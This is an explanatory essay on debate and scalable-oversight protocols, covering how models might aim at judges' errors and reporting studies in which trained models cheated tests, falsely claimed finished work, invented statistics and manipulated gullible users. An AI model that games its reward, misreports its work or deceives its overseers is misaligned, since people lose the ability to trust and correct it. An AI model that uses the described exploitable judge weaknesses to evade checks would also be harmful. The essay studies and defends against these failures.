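Dai noted that this assumes Bob picks his classifier after seeing the claim, and asked whether that was right. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set ε. In the more detailed version of the protocol, described below, Bob does see the claim first.

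Self-correction avoids the problem because the information about each answer is spread over the whole domain. For multiplication by 37 modulo 101, the corrector has 101 ways to compute f(20), one for each r, and each input appears in only two of them. If Bob could change the program's answers on 25 inputs, he would spoil at most 50 of the 101 calculations, so the majority would still be right. To make the majority wrong, he would need to change 26, just over a quarter of the domain.

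Spreading the information out isn't enough if every piece of it has to be right. Suppose we knew exactly how many programs of T's length eventually stop. We could run them all side by side until that many had stopped, and we would know that the rest never will. This count depends on the oracle's answers about every program of that length. But if the count is one too high, we wait forever, and if it is one too low, we wrongly conclude that some program never stops. A self-corrector, by contrast, works because it can compute the same value in many different ways, most of which avoid the errors.

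One possible answer to Dai is to use a narrower μ. If μ covered only questions about insecticide research, the field studies would make up a much larger share of it, and Bob could no longer mark them all. But the judge would then have to be wrong on at most 1% of questions on that topic, and on every other topic where developers wanted to use the protocol. A low overall error rate doesn't guarantee this. If a million questions are divided equally among 10,000 topics, a judge with an error rate of 1% could be wrong about everything in 100 of them.

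We could also make Bob commit to his classifier before he sees the claim. If Alice's argument in each of the 10,000 topics takes 17 changes to defeat, Bob's 10,000 marks cover only 588 topics, or about 6%. An honest Bob who knew every error in advance would lose nothing by committing early, because the bad set doesn't depend on the claim. But a Bob trained to win would put his marks where they win the most debates, which may not be where the judge is wrong. A false claim could then succeed in a topic he left unmarked.

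Neither change gives Alice a robust argument if none exists. Dai also asked which types of question have arguments that survive an ε-fraction of errors. This remains the main uncertainty about whether the protocol would be useful. For proof steps, summaries and plans, nobody has found anything like the many independent ways to compute f(20).

### Which questions to count

The protocol also needs a particular μ. This can again be either the natural distribution or the one that trained debaters produce, which Irving calls the induced distribution.

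A judge with a 1% error rate on a million natural questions would get 10,000 of them wrong. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include about ten of these. But if the debaters choose the questions, all 1,000 could come from those 10,000, and the judge would be wrong every time.

We measure two shares, the judge's errors and Bob's marks, and the result depends on which distribution we use for each. The table assumes a limit of 1% for both and a debate that concentrates on the same 1,000 unusual questions.

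| The judge is wrong on at most 1% of | Bob may mark at most 1% of | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Natural questions | Natural questions | Bob can correct every error, but he can also mark all 1,000 questions and defeat a true claim |
| Natural questions | Questions the debaters ask | The judge may be wrong on all 1,000 questions while Bob can correct only ten, so a false claim can win |
| Questions the debaters ask | Questions the debaters ask | Bob can correct every error, and Alice can win if her argument survives his changes |

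The last combination gives the best result but needs the assumption that is hardest to support. Someone would have to show that judges are right on 99% of the questions that trained AI systems choose to put to them. Further training can also change those questions, so an earlier measurement of the judges' errors might no longer apply.

One practical advantage of the induced distribution is that developers can always find out what it is by running the trained debaters and recording their questions, while they may not know the natural distribution. Irving stresses that the judge's low error rate is an assumption in both cases.

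### A frozen copy of Bob

Bob can't write his classifier down in full, because there are far too many possible questions. He also can't simply announce his marks as questions come up, because any single question is a tiny share of μ and nobody could tell whether he was keeping to the limit. Irving's solution is to use a saved copy of Bob as the classifier:

1. Give Bob the question under debate, then save a snapshot of his internal state. Call this copy Cliff.
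2. To find out whether a question is marked, restore Cliff from the snapshot and ask him whether he rejects it. Restore him again before each new question.
3. Draw many questions from μ and check that Cliff rejects no more than a share ε of them.
4. Let Alice and Bob debate. Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Cliff fixes an answer for every possible question without anyone listing them all. Alice and Bob join the debate after the snapshot, so they know what Cliff will reject. The check in step 3 needs no human judgments, so the developers can use a large sample. Out of 10,000 questions, a Cliff who rejects 1% will reject about 100. If the developers allow up to 130 rejections, this Cliff will nearly always pass, while one who rejects 2% will almost certainly fail.

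Restoring Cliff each time prevents him from treating the check differently from the debate. Guan and colleagues analyse this kind of rewinding for a verifier who questions a single prover. After a restore, the prover's reply can depend only on what happened before the snapshot and on the question it has just received. They emphasise that the guarantee fails if the prover has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. If Cliff could keep a tally in an outside file, he could reject almost nothing for the first 10,000 questions and everything afterwards. The snapshot also has to include any source of randomness he uses, or he might answer the same question differently each time.

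Experiments by Guan and colleagues suggest that rewinding is practical when the verifier controls the prover's computer. The prover computes a long encoded record of a computation but never sends it, and the verifier rewinds the prover whenever it needs to read an entry. Their oracle was a program that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels. The verifier sent it a median of about 76 questions, even for computations that would have needed 67 million. In another test, rewinding made the prover about twice as fast as a leading system that relies on cryptography. The tests show that snapshots can replace a huge written record, but they don't show whether Cliff would find a judge's mistakes, because they treated the oracle's answers as correct.

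A serious weakness, which Irving acknowledges, is that Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance. In the honeybee debate, Bob might realise only after many rounds that Alice's case depends on whether beekeepers moved their weakest colonies. Cliff, who has seen none of those rounds, has to decide whether to reject the question without knowing how much depends on it. He also has to keep his rejections across all possible questions below the limit.

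It might help to build Cliff gradually as the debate moves from the main claim to smaller ones. Irving doesn't know how to do this, because different branches of the argument can lead to the same question. Suppose one branch covers field studies, another covers laboratory tests, and each gets half of the rejection limit. Both may depend on whether a certain laboratory measured doses correctly. If Cliff rejects this question in only one branch, the question can have two different answers in the same argument. If he rejects it in both, the rejection counts against both limits.

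The guarantee is also weaker when debaters have limited computing power, because they can take into account only those sets of errors that have an efficient description. Irving suspects that something meaningful can still be proved, but isn't confident. Much depends on whether human errors follow a pattern. If judges go wrong whenever a study compares groups that differed from the start, a fairly simple rule can pick out most of the bad questions. Roger Dearnaley's comment on the post gives some support for this by describing errors caused by manipulation as directed and predictable. Errors without any such pattern could be too complicated for Bob to mark.

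### Blocking questions that exploit bias

A month after the proposal, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate, which handles debaters with limited computing power but doesn't let Bob overrule the judge. UK AISI lists combining the two ideas as an open problem, and asks whether the estimator, Bob's role in that protocol, could keep questions that exploit systematic human bias from reaching the judge.

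A simple bias shows why Bob needs a power like this. Suppose judges tend to believe anything that sounds positive. They might give an 80% chance both to "exposed colonies do as well as the others" and to "unexposed colonies do better". If Bob gives accurate probabilities, Alice can pursue a sub-claim on which the judge will disagree with him. If he copies the judge's probabilities instead, she can use the contradiction between them against him.

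If Bob could block these questions, Alice would lose this advantage. But his blocking would presumably need a limit, or he could block every question that would show he was wrong. A limit on blocking raises the same difficulties as a limit on marks, because developers have to choose a distribution to measure it on, and the questions relevant to one claim may be a tiny share of that distribution.

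In a comment on prover-estimator debate, Irving separates two requirements for safety. The first is that the full computation, with every branch followed to the end, would be safe even if small disturbances changed it. The second is that training for debate produces one of those safe results. Systematic human bias can break the first requirement before training begins. If the debate protocol tolerated some kinds of bias, the computation would not have to handle all of it.

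The second requirement can fail as well. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained AI systems to play prover-estimator debate and found that they settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Rewards that should favour honesty in theory did not reliably produce it in training. Irving's protocol would face a similar risk, because Bob's right to overrule the judge protects against the judge's errors only if training makes Bob good enough to find the changes that defeat a false argument.

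## Whether a capable model can aim at the errors that remain

In Irving's protocol, Bob needs to find the judge's errors so that he can correct them. Alice can exploit the same errors, because an argument that rests on one may win her a debate she should lose, and a more capable Alice may be better at finding them. A self-corrector for programs avoids this problem because it makes its choices after the adversary does, so it works even against an adversary who knows every input on which the program fails.

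### Who chooses last

Suppose a program that should multiply by 37 modulo 101 is wrong on five inputs. An adversary knows which five and chooses the input x for the corrector. The corrector then draws a random number r and runs the program on r and x + r. Each of the five wrong inputs affects at most two of the 101 possible values of r, so at most ten values lead to a wrong result, whatever x is. The adversary therefore can't make a trial fail more than about 10% of the time, and the majority result of 11 trials is still almost always right.

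Now suppose the adversary chooses last. The corrector works with about a million numbers and draws r for each of its 11 trials, and then the adversary decides where the program is wrong. One wrong answer in each of six trials is enough to control the majority, so an error rate of six in a million makes the corrector fail every time. The corrector could tolerate an error rate of almost 25% when it chose after the adversary.

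The adversary could also decide each of the program's answers as the query arrives. If it sees only the current query, it still gains nothing, because each query is a uniformly random number that carries no information about x. To sabotage the result for x, it would have to give wrong answers on a large share of all inputs, which a self-tester would detect.

In oversight, the order is usually reversed. The judge's weaknesses exist before the debate starts, and the model then influences what the judge sees. In prover-estimator debate, for example, Alice writes the sub-claims and picks the one on which the debate continues. Because she doesn't pick at random, the judge may err far more often on the questions it gets than on the natural distribution of questions.

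The model also chooses the wording. Suppose there are 1,000 claims and 100 ways to word each, which makes 100,000 questions. A judge who is wrong on 1% of the questions is wrong on 1,000, and those errors could fall on one wording of every claim. A model that can identify those wordings could then get a wrong verdict on any claim.

Finally, the model can adapt to its judge. If a judge keeps asking about sample sizes, the model can base its argument on something else. Giving each question to a new judge prevents this within one debate, but training over thousands of debates lets the model adapt in much the same way, because it learns which errors judges in general miss.

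Some protocols restore part of the right order. In Chen and colleagues' spot checks, the verifier randomly picks which answers to check after the prover has committed to them. This doesn't help with false answers that the judge believes, because those pass even when they are checked.

### How selection finds errors that nobody was looking for

A model can exploit a judge's errors without representing the judge or aiming to fool anyone. A process that produces many outputs and keeps the highest-scoring ones is enough.

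Suppose a model writes reports on the insecticide, and a reward model trained on human judgments scores them from 0 to 1. For 99% of the reports, the score equals the true quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The other 1% contain the flaw about the moved hives, in a form that judges find especially convincing. These reports are worthless but score 1. The developers collect N reports from the model and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N.

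| Reports written (N) | Chance that the winner has the flaw | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Choosing the report that the reward model scores highest out of ten helps, because that report is usually good. Out of 500, the chosen report is nearly always worthless, even though the reward model is still wrong on only 1% of the reports that the model writes. Neither the scores, which keep rising, nor comparisons by the reward model reveal the problem. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that the best of N answers beats a fresh answer with probability N/(N + 1) by the reward model's own scores, which is 99% for N = 100, while the true loss can be large.

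Theorists call that loss regret, the gap between the true quality of the chosen answer and the quality of the best answer the method could have hoped for. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a low average error in the reward doesn't guarantee low regret. They measure the error by e², the average squared difference between score and true quality over the answers the model ordinarily gives. In the example, e² is 0.01 and e is 0.1. For any e up to 1/4 and any sufficiently large N, they construct a case in which best-of-N has a regret of at least roughly

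e · √N,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The worst-case loss therefore doubles whenever N quadruples, until it reaches the end of the scale.

A better way of choosing can't avoid the problem completely. Huang and colleagues also prove that for any method there are cases with a regret of at least ¼ · e · √C, where C measures how rare the desired answers are in the model's ordinary output. If we want answers as good as the model's best 1%, C is 100, so with e = 0.1 some cases have a regret of at least 0.25. This is possible because a small average error can hide a large error on rare answers, including the ones we want.

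They do give a method that gets as close to this limit as possible, up to a constant factor. It picks a report at random, weighting each one by how far its score exceeds a cut-off. In the example, with a cut-off of 0.5, the flawed reports get only about 5% of the weight because there are so few of them. The average true quality is then about 0.73, even if the model writes a million reports. In tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while this method's didn't fall.

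How bad best-of-N looks depends partly on how we measure the reward model's errors. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer wins. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises this objection to squared error and proves that best-of-N is optimal if we instead measure how often the reward model misranks pairs of answers. It still proposes a different algorithm to reduce the exploitation of reward errors.

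These theorems are about choosing among finished answers. Reinforcement learning also moves a model towards outputs that score well, so it can go wrong in the same way, but how far it moves the model depends on the method and on when the developers stop training.

### Random errors are much safer

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that if the judge fails 1% of the time, the expected reward changes by only 0.01, so a model trained on that reward should still avoid very bad actions. This seems to contradict the points above.

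The argument is right for random failures. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and on every question the judge has a 1% chance of giving an arbitrary verdict. A worthless answer then has an expected reward of at most 0.01, and a perfect one has at least 0.99. Only answers whose true quality differs by about 0.01 or less can be ranked in the wrong order. In the honeybee example, the average change in reward is also at most 0.01, but all of it comes from 1% of the reports, each of which gains a full point. Optimization is sensitive to the largest error it can reach, and the average error is a poor guide to how large that is.

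Christiano's argument also depends on the reward averaging over many verdicts. If developers ask a judge once about each of 500 reports and keep a top scorer, they may keep a bad report that got a lucky verdict. Asking the judge again would expose that report, but not one that exploits a systematic error.

Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument, that mistakes concentrate where reviewers miss them. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of mistake, and reviewers catch 90 of them. Training removes 80 of the 90. Reviewers now miss half of the 20 kinds that remain, up from a tenth of the original 100. A reviewer who had learned that most mistakes are easy to spot would now be overconfident. In this example the number of undetected kinds stays at 10, but selection for high scores can add new ones, as it does when the model writes 500 reports.

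This is an argument rather than an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues say many of current models' errors are still relatively easy to catch. They cite figures from spring 2026 for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. They expect errors to become harder to catch as tasks become harder to verify.

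### What happened when models trained on approval

In the best-known experiment on real judges, by Wen and colleagues in 2024, students became worse at judging a model's programs after the model had trained on a stand-in for human approval. The experiment also tested reading comprehension. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long story was right, with the help of a model's answer and argument. They accepted 46.7% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained with a reward model built from general human preferences and 70.2% afterward, although its accuracy hardly improved. Wen and colleagues found that the model had learned to invent statistics and to argue more consistently for wrong answers.

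This half of the evidence has since become much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that it cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the stories. The trained model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could reward only how convincing an answer sounded.

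Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original effect depended on more than the shortened stories.

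They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with people. They found a milder form of the same problem in the programming half, where the code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, but didn't rerun that half. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their results suggest that this incentive matters most when being right is difficult or the judge can't recognise a right answer, which are the cases where people want scalable oversight.

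Another study found results similar to the original's. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark about selling products, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading.

### Models that learn whom to mislead

Training can also teach a model to recognise where the errors are. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs again. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a few were gullible and rewarded the model for encouraging the desire.

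Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It still did this when the background didn't describe the 2% as gullible, as long as something else set them apart. In the terms used for judges, the 2% were a bad set that the model could recognise, and a low average error rate gave no protection.

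The targeting also hid the problem from standard tests for flattery and toxic language, where the model trained with 2% gullible users scored no worse than before training. Using another AI system to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings but not in others. In a ticket-booking setting, this filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

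It is hard to say whether the model did this on purpose. When it wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes described manipulating users, and it nearly always justified this as being for their own good. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and training alone can explain the behaviour. The users were also simulated, and Williams and colleagues think paid annotators would be harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It could still learn to exploit errors that most annotators share.

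### How well a model can persuade when it tries

A model that tried to mislead its judge would need to be persuasive, and current models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy, and the people they talked to rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, while 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. In the fourth, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

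The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the speed and message length of a human debater, they made about 12, and their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. This is encouraging for procedures that ask a judge one small question at a time, because such procedures leave little room for a large number of claims.

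More worryingly, people could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is less reassuring for oversight than for politics, because a judge's verdict enters the training data straight away.

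The experiments differ from oversight in important ways. The researchers told the models to persuade, and most of the topics were policies with no agreed right answer. Nobody asked the participants to look for mistakes or paid them for finding any, and no second AI system argued the other side.

None of the studies above shows a model working out where a careful judge goes wrong and then steering a debate towards those questions, and none tested a procedure designed to withstand wrong answers. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that models can't steer debates this way, because a successful attempt would look like an ordinary correct verdict.

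The same error rate would do more harm if the system chose which answers to get wrong. If a system gives a million answers and 1% are wrong at random, most of the 10,000 errors will probably be on unimportant questions. A system that chose its errors could make them on the 10,000 questions that matter most. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs where the stakes are high, so that no single answer decides the outcome. Averaging works against occasional failures, but not against a system that gives the same wrong answer every time.

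### Measuring how hard errors are to find

One response is to ask how hard the judge's errors are to find, rather than how common they are. Christiano calls this difficulty the judge's security. If questions that the judge gets badly wrong are hard enough to find, nobody will come across one in practice, even if many exist.

Two judges with the same error rate can differ greatly in how easily a model can exploit them. Suppose each is wrong on one question in a million. One is wrong whenever a question uses a certain rare statistical term, so a model that finds the pattern can produce any number of questions that this judge gets wrong. The other judge's errors follow no pattern, and finding each one takes about a million attempts.

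Security amplification is Christiano's name for any procedure that makes a judge more secure, and meta-execution was the main candidate. Each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Doubling the difficulty each round makes an attack about a million times harder after 20 rounds, while adding the original difficulty each round makes it only 21 times harder. The judge also has to be fairly secure already, because the procedure can't fix one who fails on a large share of ordinary questions.

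Part of the idea is again to let the judge's side choose last. If the judges in meta-execution randomly vary how they write to each other, an attacker can't simply insert a phrase that makes judges fail. The attacker has to create a situation in which the judges are likely to write the phrase themselves despite the randomness.

Christiano saw one possible limit, which is that further rounds might never make some bad arguments harder to use. Such an argument would convince a judge, a summary of the judge's reasoning would convince a second judge that the first was right, and so on at every level. He found it hard to think of a plausible example, and wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should count as a trick.

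A more practical difficulty is that nobody can measure security directly. If a team of experts searches for errors for a month and finds none, we learn only that any remaining errors are hard for those experts to find, and a more capable model might find them in an hour. Christiano also noted that security amplification can't directly protect a judge from the model the judge is helping to train, because each round of amplification includes training that somebody has to oversee.

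### Limiting the model's free choices

Another defence is to give the model fewer answers to choose from. Most tasks have a huge number of acceptable answers, and UK AISI warns that a model could use this freedom to leave openings for later attacks or to hide messages. The model could presumably also use it to find an answer that the judge gets wrong.

Suppose a report has 30 places where two wordings are equally good, which gives about a billion versions. If judges are wrong about one version in a million, about 1,000 versions fool them. A model that can choose any version could submit one of these every time, while a random choice would hit one only once in a million reports. If the model can choose only from ten versions drawn at random, the chance that any of them fools the judges is at most one in 100,000.

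UK AISI uses the term "unexploitable search" for a method that would enforce this kind of randomness, and lists it as an open problem. It suggests testing training methods that reward varied output or penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Huang and colleagues' weighted choice is similar in that it limits how much selection can raise the probability of any one answer.

The hard part is deciding which versions are equally good. This may be easy for two wordings of a sentence, but comparing two ways of analysing the bee deaths relies on the same judgment that may be wrong. The model also writes the versions, so somebody has to check that it hasn't left out the honest ones.

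Removing deliberate mistakes would help even if accidental ones remained. UK AISI expects accidental mistakes at an argument's weak points to do less harm than deliberate ones, and thinks a weaker form of stability might be enough to protect against deliberate mistakes alone. It asks researchers to make this intuition precise.

### Checks that work after any conversation

The most rigorous defence is to use checks whose chance of catching a false claim doesn't depend on anything the model has said. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. The schedule must meet J requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. The organiser picks one at random and checks it against fixed records. If there are any conflicts, this check finds one with probability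 at least 1/J, however persuasive the model has been.

In their protocol, the organiser can ask the model anything, but only checks like this count as evidence. The organiser rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a limit set in advance, whatever strategy the model uses, even one that adapts to every earlier question. The protocol restores the order that protects a self-corrector, because the claim and the records stay the same and the random choice comes last.

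The proof allows for human mistakes, but even rare ones can cause many true claims to be rejected. Suppose every false claim breaks at least 10% of the requirements, and the organiser makes a mistake on at most 2% of checks. A false claim then passes each check at most 92% of the time, and it takes 36 checks to bring the chance of accepting it below 5%. If the organiser wrongly fails a true claim on 2% of checks, that claim passes all 36 only about 48% of the time. Adding checks reduces the chance of accepting a false claim but increases the chance of rejecting a true one.

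The method also depends on false claims breaking many requirements. If a false claim might break only one of 100 requirements, even a perfect organiser would need 299 random checks to meet the same 5% limit, and could check all 100 instead.

The 2% limit on the organiser's mistakes has to hold after any conversation too. This is plausible when the organiser only has to compare two entries in a timetable, because the model's messages don't change the entries, but much less plausible when the organiser has to decide whether an inference is sound. Zhang and colleagues' theorems assume the limit, and their experiments used AI systems in place of human reviewers, so neither shows what the limit would be for people.

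In the honeybee report, a judge could check randomly chosen figures against the original studies in this way. But the judge can't look up whether it matters that beekeepers moved their weakest colonies. Nobody has a check with a known chance of exposing an error on a question like that, and the judge has to rely partly on the model's explanation.
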